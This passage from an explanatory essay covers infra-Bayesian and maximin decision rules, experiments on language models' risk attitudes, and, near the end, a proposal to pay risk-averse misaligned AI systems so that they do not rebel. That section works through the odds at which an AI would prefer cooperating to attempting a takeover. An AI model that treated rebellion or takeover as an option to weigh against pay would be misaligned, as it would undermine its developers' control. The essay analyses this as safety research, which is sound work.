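Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, set out a simple version of the framework. In each round the agent chooses an action a, sees an observation o and gets a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A hypothesis, or *model*, M gives each action a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures never changes the worst case.)

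Nature may pick any distribution in M(a). It may pick a different one each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if nature always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once. The value of an action under M is its worst expected reward,

f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)],

and the *maximin value* of the model is the highest of these, V_M = max over a of f_M(a). The regret of a policy π over T rounds is its largest possible shortfall from that value:

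Regret(π, M, T) = max over environments consistent with M of (T · V_M − E[total reward]).

This differs from the regret in minimax regret, which compares the agent's choice with the best one in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because in some multi-step tasks, the unavoidable hindsight regret grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Suppose there are two actions, each of which pays 1 or nothing, and the agent considers two models.

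| Model | Chance that action 1 pays | Chance that action 2 pays | Maximin choice | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.5 | Action 2 | 0.5 |
| Sharp | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.5 | Action 1 | 0.8 |

An agent with only the broad model can take action 2 forever and have no regret. If it also has the sharp model, and that model is true, taking action 2 forever falls short by 0.3 a round. An agent with low regret against both models must therefore eventually earn at least about 0.8 a round when the sharp model is true, and at least about 0.5 when only the broad model is true.

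The agent can do this by trying action 1 and returning to action 2 if the results are too poor. Under the broad model, a hundred trials reduce its total payoff by at most 10 units on average, or 0.001 a round over 10,000 rounds. The agent has to keep checking, though, because action 1's success rate could be 85 per cent for a while and then drop to 40 per cent.

In general, an agent with low regret against every model in its class earns at least roughly what the most optimistic true model guarantees. This guarantee depends heavily on which models are in the class. If action 1 pays 70 per cent of the time, the sharp model is false and the agent is guaranteed only 0.5, although a standard learning algorithm would soon find that action 1 is better.

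### How quickly such an agent can learn

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) treats this kind of learning as a zero-sum game between the agent and nature, and proves upper bounds on regret for some classes of models. Appel and Kosoy's more general 2025 theory assumes that the agent knows the reward function and that at least one model in its class is true. The second assumption is still a realizability assumption, but a much weaker one, because a true model can leave most of the world unspecified.

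The prediction method works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions fall outside what that model allows. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the agent's rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Since no bettor can end up with more than this total, none can keep profiting from the market's errors, so those errors must stay small. The agent then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help it tell the remaining models apart.

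Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two settings. In the first, robust linear bandits, Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a model. In the second, the agent faces a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps in each of T episodes. The table leaves out logarithms, constants and some factors that did not change.

| Setting | Earlier limit on regret | 2025 limit |
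|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | Z² · √T | Z · √T |
| Robust Markov decision processes | H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3) | H · √(S³ · A · T) |

When regret grows as √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T, so playing 100 times as many rounds makes it 10 times smaller. Under the earlier limit for robust decision processes, the same increase makes it only about 4.6 times smaller.

The improvement may take a long time to appear. With 10 states and 4 actions, the new limit falls below the earlier one only after about 40 million episodes. This comparison leaves out one factor of H in the earlier limit, which comes from a different assumption about the size of rewards.

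The larger practical problem is that no known efficient algorithm achieves the new limit for robust decision processes, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether one exists. An efficient algorithm does exist for the closely related problem of learning a zero-sum game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves. In a robust decision process the opponent is nature, and the agent usually cannot see which distribution nature picked.

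Partial hypotheses can also be slow to learn. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) gives the example of predicting a car's motion from physics without assuming anything about the driver. The learner predicts a set of possible outcomes, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual outcome or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, one particular input must get the label 1, and every other input may get 0 or 1. A learner may make 999 mistakes before it finds the true hypothesis, because seeing a 1 never shows that a 0 was impossible. If each hypothesis instead fixed the label of every input, and one of them were true, a good learner would make at most nine mistakes.

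### Does the agent assume the worst about everything?

Kosoy argues that a worst-case agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This is a reply to the common complaint that such an agent should plan as though it will have a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent has a prior over many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. If that limit holds, the agent learns it and plans accordingly. Hypotheses under which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't affect its choices, because all actions do equally badly under them.

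This partly answers the worry, raised by Soares's tennis example, that a maxmin agent's behaviour depends on how wide a set its designer happened to choose. Experience now helps to narrow the set, although the designer still chooses the class of hypotheses.

The answer also assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes it makes while learning. Suppose that under one hypothesis a first move of X leads to permanent success and Y to permanent ruin, while under another the reverse is true. No agent can have low regret under both, because it learns which hypothesis is true only after making an irreversible move.

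*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for small problems without changing states. One test used a slot machine with two arms. Arm 1 paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of a payoff, and would have done so even if arm 1 had kept paying more. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. But as Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed pairs as equally likely would also have chosen arm 2.

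In their more informative "trap bandit", one arm gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has none and plans for the worse case. Regret here is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is risky.

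| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, its regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. Pulling the worse arm 99 times would produce the same regret, so the agent apparently avoided the better arm almost throughout and gathered hardly any evidence that it was safe. Whether such an agent's caution seems reasonable or excessive depends largely on what its designer lets it learn.

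An agent can also meet a regret bound while making known mistakes, because the bound covers only the total reward. In the example with the stream of bits, suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever the bit is 1. If its model doesn't specify the bits, the agent is guaranteed only that it will lose no more than 10 points a round. If the bits alternate, it loses an average of 5 points a round, so it can lose another point each round by choosing Y and still do better than its guarantee.

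Adding a model in which every second bit is 0 closes this gap by lowering the guaranteed loss to 5. But other sequences will still fit none of the agent's models closely. Kosoy replies that a natural algorithm would choose Y only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. That seems right, but the bound does not require an algorithm to behave this way.

### Why the worst case?

An agent facing ambiguity could consider the worst case, the best case or a blend of the two, so ambiguity alone doesn't obviously justify maximin. Kosoy's first reason for using the worst case is that it gives a guarantee, and best-case reasoning gives no comparable one. If a model in a learnable class is true, an agent using the worst case eventually gets at least that model's maximin value.

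The second reason is *learnability*. A class of models is learnable under a decision rule if a patient enough agent that doesn't know which model is true can follow a single policy that scores almost as well under each model as the best policy for that model. Under maximin, a class of finite models is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other. This also seems to hold under rules that never penalise ambiguity, but those rules assume that ambiguity will resolve in the agent's favour.

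Some mixtures can make such classes unlearnable, such as the worst case for one reward plus either the worst case for a different reward or a term that favours ambiguity, like the best case for a different reward. An agent that cared about its worst-case profit plus its best-case popularity might be unable to learn how to act. Kosoy has asked whether any other continuous rules are learnable. If there are none, that would be a new kind of argument for maximin, because the classical axioms do not involve learning.

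The argument does not exclude Hurwicz's rule, which blends the worst and best cases of the same reward. That rule is learnable, and Kosoy shows that it reduces to maximin with a narrower set. Under the broad model above, an agent that gives equal weight to both cases scores action 1 at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and so prefers action 1 to action 2.

Mixing the distribution that is best for action 1, a 90 per cent chance of paying, half and half with every distribution in the set narrows the range for action 1 from 0.4–0.9 to 0.65–0.9. A maximin agent with the new range also scores action 1 at 0.65 and makes the same choice as the Hurwicz agent. The same method works for any set and any weight. No other action can overtake the Hurwicz agent's choice, because each scores at most its own best case under the added distribution. The choice between maximin and Hurwicz's rule is therefore partly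 a choice about how wide to make the set.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

A learning agent also has to revise its sets of distributions. Kosoy told Filan that the obvious method, updating each distribution separately, leads to dynamic inconsistency. An agent could avoid this by fixing its whole policy in advance, but then it would have no way to update.

Infra-Bayesianism replaces each distribution with a pair (m, b). The *measure* m is like a probability distribution, except that its total need not be 1, and the *offset* b is a fixed amount of value. The agent scores a plan by the lowest value of E_m[payoff] + b over all its pairs. When it observes an event, it makes two changes to each pair:

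- It cuts m down to the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them back up.
- It adds to b the value that its plan would have earned in the outcomes that did not happen.

A final rescaling does not affect the ranking of plans. The agent does not scale m back up, so a distribution that gave the observed event a probability of 1 per cent has much less influence on later choices than one that gave it 50 per cent.

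This prevents the maxmin agent's sure loss on the $100 ticket, which pays out on heads if A occurs and on tails if it does not. Suppose the agent planned to keep the ticket however the coin lands, and it lands heads. If A has probability p, the tails branch adds an offset of 50(1 − p). Keeping the ticket is worth 50p + 50(1 − p) = $50 for every p. Selling it for $11 is worth 5.5 + 50(1 − p), which is $10.50 in the worst case, when p is 0.9. The agent therefore keeps the ticket.

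To do this, the agent has to remember what it would have done after tails and how much that was worth. If it had planned to sell after tails, selling after heads would also be better, at $11 against $10.50. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, and Kosoy regards the link with reinforcement learning as the main contribution.

### Newcomb's problem

The world is especially hard to model when it contains something that predicts the agent. In *Newcomb's problem*, the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the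 closed box, because that choice is evidence that it contains the large prize.

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent a perfect predictor as a set of two environments, one for each prediction. The framework assigns an infinite reward to any choice that proves the prediction wrong. With prizes of $1 and $10, the payoffs are as follows.

| Choice | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
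|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | Infinite | $10 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

The infinite rewards are never the worst case, so the agent ignores the possibility that the predictor is wrong and takes one box.

This approach agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions are given a probability of zero, but the two differ in *counterfactual mugging*. In that problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent following causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its offset still includes the tails branch, and paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950 across both branches.

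*Updateless decision theory* also recommends paying, because it judges a policy from the agent's standpoint before it observed anything. The charge of copying is therefore more plausible for this theory. Kosoy accepts the resemblance but argues that nobody had fully formalized updateless decision theory before.

The match is not perfect. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small prize when it sees the large box full. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees the large box full, so it cannot prove the prediction wrong and collect the infinite reward. It therefore has no reason to adopt the policy that would earn it the large prize, and the framework needs further changes to handle this version.

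Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, with the same prizes and an imperfect predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor is right with probability α, the expected reward is

10 · [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below 0.55. The agent chose the best policy in both cases, but it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no ambiguity to guard against. Any agent that chose p to maximise this formula would have done equally well, whatever its attitude to worst cases.

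## Which decision rules do language models follow?

Researchers have to infer a large language model's decision rule from its choices, because developers do not program one into it. The model learns to continue text and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To infer the rule, most researchers have offered models the same kinds of gambles that economists offer people.

### Inferring a rule from choices

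The simplest method is to offer a model a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, then raise the sure amount until the model switches to it. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. But one certainty equivalent rarely identifies a rule. The earlier agent with square-root utility valued an even chance of $100 at $25, but so would an agent that valued money in proportion to its amount and treated a 50 per cent chance as 25 per cent. Varying the odds helps, because rules that agree on one gamble can disagree on others. The table gives the certainty equivalents for four agents.

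| Agent | 50% chance of $100 | 99% chance of $100 | Unknown chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, guessing 50% if the chance is unknown | $50 | $99 | $50 |
| Expected utility with square-root utility, same guess | $25 | $98 | $25 |
| Maxmin expected utility, allowing any unknown chance, utility proportional to money | $50 | $99 | $0 |
| Maximin | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Researchers therefore ask it many times and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of choosing option a is

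exp(κ · EU(a)) / Σ exp(κ · EU(b)),

where the sum covers every option b on offer. If κ is zero, the agent chooses at random. As κ grows, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more and more reliably.

A model's choices are harder to interpret when the prompt does not state the odds, because the model may refuse a gamble either because it is risk-averse or because it estimates that a loss is likely. Researchers can ask the model for its estimate, but its choice may depend on a different one.

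### Gambles with stated odds

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Each choice was between a sure payment of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30 to 70 per cent chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5 to 15 per cent above or below the sure payment. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value passed the sure payment, although the prompt did not instruct it to maximise anything. Its fitted utility function was nearly linear. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely responded to expected value.

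Tak and colleagues also tested the four axioms of expected utility, and models that reasoned satisfied them more often. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a good score partly reflects following that instruction. In the continuity test, the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100 per cent. It scores well if it switches only once, which a maximin agent would also do, at 100 per cent. The independence test is better at detecting a maximin agent, because such an agent stops preferring $30 to $20 once each comes with the same chance of getting only $10.

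When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled. Maximin could explain this, but so could a square-root utility function, since an agent with one would also have refused every gamble in the set. Such an agent would have accepted the most generous gambles only if the chance of winning had been above about 87 per cent.

Larger commercial models differ widely in how much they will risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. The models knew how many of the ten boxes were of each colour, with splits ranging from 6:4 to 9:1.

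| Model | Share of its points the model usually bet |
|---|---|
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% at every split |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% |
| GPT-4o | Below 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Below 30%, rising when the odds were good |

All five nearly always bet on the more likely colour. If a bet wins or loses the amount staked, an agent that maximises expected value bets as much as it can at every split, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to doing this. An agent with logarithmic utility bets 20 per cent of what it has at a 6:4 split and 80 per cent at 9:1. The human participants also raised their bets sharply as the odds improved. GPT-4o made middling bets that changed much less with the odds, and they fit neither pattern well.

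The two boldest models were the only two that reason at length before answering, which fits the results for Qwen3. Among older models without such reasoning, greater capability seems to have had a different effect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions from psychology to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. In one pair of questions, the first gives the model $1,000 and a choice between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. The second gives it $2,000 and a choice between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer a sure $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

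Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility improved its answers only modestly. These studies used different models and questions, but they suggest that reasoning before answering does more than model size to bring choices close to expected value.

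### Betting on one's own ability

Most real decisions come without stated odds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A program that passed every test earned $1, a program that failed any test lost $1, and declining earned nothing. Each model went through 512 runs of nine contracts and could see the results of its earlier contracts in that run. Each model could complete half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

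Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They turned off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chances of success.

For each contract, the model gave its estimated chance of success and then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, and looked for a threshold p(w) such that the model accepted when its estimate was higher and declined when it was lower. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

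p(w) · u(w + 1) + (1 − p(w)) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Starting from u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, this equation gives the model's utility for every other level of profit.

An agent that maximises expected value has a threshold of 50 per cent. A maximin agent declines every contract it might fail. All the models were in between, with some risk aversion at every level of profit. For most of them it was roughly constant, except that it fell once they had lost more than $2. Constant absolute risk aversion would give the same threshold at every level of profit,

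p = 1/(1 + exp(−α)),

so a threshold of 80 per cent, for example, would mean that α was about 1.39 per dollar.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth round, and its profits rose, although its stated estimates fell only slightly.

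The fitted curves make the evidence for rationality look stronger than it is. Any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100 per cent produce a utility function that rises with profit, so finding such a function shows nothing beyond the fact that the models kept to thresholds. The models also wrote their estimate and decision in a single line, so the decision may simply have followed from the number just before it.

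A high threshold could come from the prompt rather than from risk aversion, because the prompt told the model to decline any contract it was not confident of completing. A risk-neutral agent that knew its estimates were too high would also set its threshold above 50 per cent. A maxmin agent with utility proportional to money would do the same if it treated an estimate of 80 per cent as any probability from 50 per cent upwards. The experiment is good evidence against plain maximin, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

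In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a particular condition. In separate conversations, they asked the models to diagnose each patient or defer.

The main test needs no assumptions about what the model values. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the first group turns out to have more heart disease, the model's decisions used information that its estimates left out.

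This happened in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning separately. Knowing the decision as well as the estimate reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions still mostly moved in a consistent direction as the estimates rose, clearly so in nine combinations and clearly not in one. For the stronger models, a stated estimate is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the belief behind a decision. Passing both tests would not show that a model maximises expected utility, because some agents that guard against a worst case would also pass.

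### How closely do choices track expected utility?

Another approach is to infer the beliefs from the choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fitted the softmax rule to choices by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, it chose among urns that paid $0 to $3, some with unknown contents. Each model made 300 choices per task at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its output is.

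In the urn tasks, GPT-4o's κ fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to about 52 at temperature 1.5. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and two options differ by 0.02, a model with a κ of 110 chooses the better option about 90 per cent of the time, and a model with a κ of 52 chooses it about 74 per cent. The table shows the change in κ per one-point rise in temperature.

| Model | Task | Change in κ | 90% interval |
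|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | Urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

Raising the temperature made GPT-4o less consistent in both tasks but had no clear effect on Claude. However, the insurance test could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more for Claude, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

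A high κ means that a model's choices closely fit expected utility under some set of beliefs, but it doesn't rule out maxmin expected utility. Suppose a maxmin agent knows only that an urn's chance of paying is between 30 and 70 per cent. It will treat the urn as though the chance were 30 per cent, so its estimated belief may be 30 per cent and its κ may be high. Helzner accepts that the study cannot distinguish dislike of ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise.

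In the study, the model first wrote an assessment of each claim or urn and then chose among the assessments, so a higher temperature could have affected the results through either step.

### Is a cautious model cautious everywhere?

A model with a risk attitude of its own should show it in more than one kind of task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4, along with 100 people. The models steered a drone through unpredictable wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money among investments of differing volatility.

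Each model completed 100 trials per task. In each trial the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and its action fell into one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve showing the average category at each danger rating and used the area under it to measure risk-taking.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. If the orders were random, the chance of five given models matching in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. Any of the six models could have been the one left out, so the chance of some five matching is at most 1 in 2,400, and the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

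This difference may reflect how the models use the rating scale rather than their attitudes to risk, though. A model that gives high danger ratings will look bold, because it behaves at a rating of 60 the way another model behaves at 30. If it uses the scale this way in every task, it will keep its place in the ranking without being more willing to take risks. Comparing the models' actions in identical situations, without using their own ratings, would help to settle this.

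In all three tasks, the models became more cautious as their danger ratings rose. This fits many rules, including expected utility and maxmin expected utility. It is harder to explain with plain maximin, under which a danger matters only if it changes the worst possible result. The models also varied much less than the people did, so their stable order doesn't mean that the differences between them were large.

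### Urns with unknown contents

The best candidate for worst-case behaviour comes from Tak and colleagues' version of Ellsberg's problem. In a typical prompt, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn paid $30. Most of the small open models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

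Three models were exceptions. Without reasoning, Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B still clearly favoured the known urn, although it treated stated odds almost exactly as expected value requires.

Maxmin expected utility fits this combination. Plain maximin does not, for the same reason as with Ellsberg's original bets: both urns might pay nothing.

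But an expected utility maximiser would also choose the known urn for a bet on red if it thought the unknown urn probably held fewer red balls than black. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to offer the same bet on black. A model that preferred the known urn for both colours would be acting as though red and black each had a chance below 50 per cent in the unknown urn, which no single probability distribution allows. Letting the model choose which colour to bet on would also be a good test.

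Choosing the known urn nearly every time also doesn't mean the preference is strong. An expected utility maximiser that thinks red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns, so a small habit of breaking ties towards the known one could produce the same result. The experimenter could measure the strength of the preference by removing red balls from the known urn until the model switched. If it switched at 24 red balls, it would hardly be guarding against the worst case. If it still preferred a known urn with one red ball in 50, that would be much better evidence for maxmin expected utility with a very wide set of distributions.

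Alternatively, the models may have learned the usual answer to a famous puzzle. Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks, and a model could reproduce the common human choice without applying any general rule about unknown odds. Testing models on less familiar problems with the same structure would help to show whether they are applying such a rule or repeating a learned answer.

### When words replace numbers

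A rule is more useful for prediction if it survives a change of wording. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested this with *prospect theory*, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and may give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. They used the value function

v(x) = x^σ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^σ for a loss of size −x,

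where σ below 1 makes the agent less sensitive to each extra dollar, and λ above 1 makes losses count more than equal gains. A third number, γ, describes how the agent distorts probabilities and equals 1 if it takes them at face value.

Seven models each answered 35 questions 256 times. The theory fitted acceptably for five of them.

| Model | σ | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
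| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 |
| People in an earlier study | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 |

The values of σ are fairly close together, but λ ranges from almost ignoring losses to counting them four times as heavily as gains. The researchers kept the models from doing their usual calculations, either by turning reasoning off or by telling them not to work out expected values. That probably explains why the models look more risk-averse here than Qwen3-4B did when it was free to reason.

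Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the percentages with expressions such as "highly likely". They estimated what each expression meant to a model by having it choose between the same prize with a stated percentage chance and with the expression, and finding the percentage at which it chose each equally often. Even with the meanings matched, λ and γ changed considerably for most models, while σ was fairly stable. The larger models were steadier than the smaller ones, but none was fully consistent.

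A maxmin agent would also change its behaviour when words replaced numbers. If it took "likely" to mean 60 to 80 per cent, it would use 60 per cent for a prize and 80 per cent for a loss. Since the matching involved only prizes, the agent would seem more averse to losses with words than with numbers. But Wang, Lin and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in the changes, so this is at best part of the explanation. Fitted values like these describe how a model answers a particular set of questions, and I wouldn't rely on them to predict its choices in another format.

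### Which rule fits best?

No single rule fits all these results. Expected value is the best first guess for reasoning models given explicit odds. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3-4B, and the bets of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also support it. Expected utility with moderate risk aversion is a good description, though not the only one, of the GPT, Claude and Llama models that bet on their own programming without reasoning. Maxmin expected utility is a plausible account of how some small open models treat unknown odds, but nobody has tested it against the obvious alternatives. Plain maximin fits worst, because the models generally respond to probabilities even when the worst outcome stays the same.

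These conclusions may already be out of date because all the models tested came out before 2026. Changing the prompt or turning on reasoning could change behaviour more than switching models would.

Answers about hypothetical gambles are also weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has tools and its actions have real consequences. A model may not even accept the premise of the gamble. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30.

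An agent's beliefs can also change while it works. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems, allowed up to 70 tool calls on each, and asked for an estimate of success after every call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. If its estimates kept rising, an agent with a fixed threshold for taking risks would therefore take more risks late in a task, even though its attitude to risk had not changed. This could not be predicted from its answers to a questionnaire about gambles.

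The contract experiment comes closest to a realistic test, because the model had to do the work and could fail, but the dollars were imaginary. A better test would put the gamble inside the task. For example, a coding agent could choose between a slow method that is certain to preserve its work and a fast one that might destroy it. The experimenter would vary the chance of destruction and let the loss happen. An agent that chose the fast method despite a small chance of destruction would not be following maximin.

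## Would risk-averse AI systems be safer?

Developers could try to choose an AI system's attitude to risk as well as measure it. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They worry about *misaligned* AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might have little to lose by rebelling, because its developers would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its goals openly.

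Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers pay an AI for its work, let it spend the money on almost anything it likes, and stop paying if it rebels, so that rebelling would put its income at risk. This would be affordable only if the AI were risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. It would not have to value money for its own sake. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, can spend money on making them, and it will be risk-averse in money if the first few hundred matter far more to it than the rest. The proposal is a backup in case attempts to give the AI good goals fail.

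### A small payment against a takeover

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of giving it control of everything, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its developer promises it x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that the developer will pay. If the AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01 per dollar, we can write its utility function as u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), which starts at 0 and never quite reaches 1.

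The expected utility of rebelling is therefore just under 0.5, however much the universe is worth. The AI prefers to cooperate if

0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that exp(−0.01x) must be below 1/51, so x must be above 100 · ln 51, or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough.

A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe even if it were certain the developer would pay. If it thought the chance of payment was 51 per cent, it would want more than 98 per cent. Milder risk aversion does not help much. An AI with square-root utility would want a quarter of the universe if payment were certain, or 96 per cent at a 51 per cent chance of payment. The CARA agent is cheap to pay because its utility has a ceiling, and a few hundred dollars brings it close to that ceiling.

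If the AI assigns probability p to being paid and probability s to a takeover succeeding, the payment has to exceed (1/α) · ln(p/(p − s)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% or more | No payment is enough |

The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future pay. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1 per cent of what leading companies charge to use their best models. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more than the minimum, partly in case the developer has misjudged the AI and partly because AI systems may deserve fair pay. They would also pay every running copy separately, since a copy may not care about money that goes to the others.

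### Why plain maximin would not work

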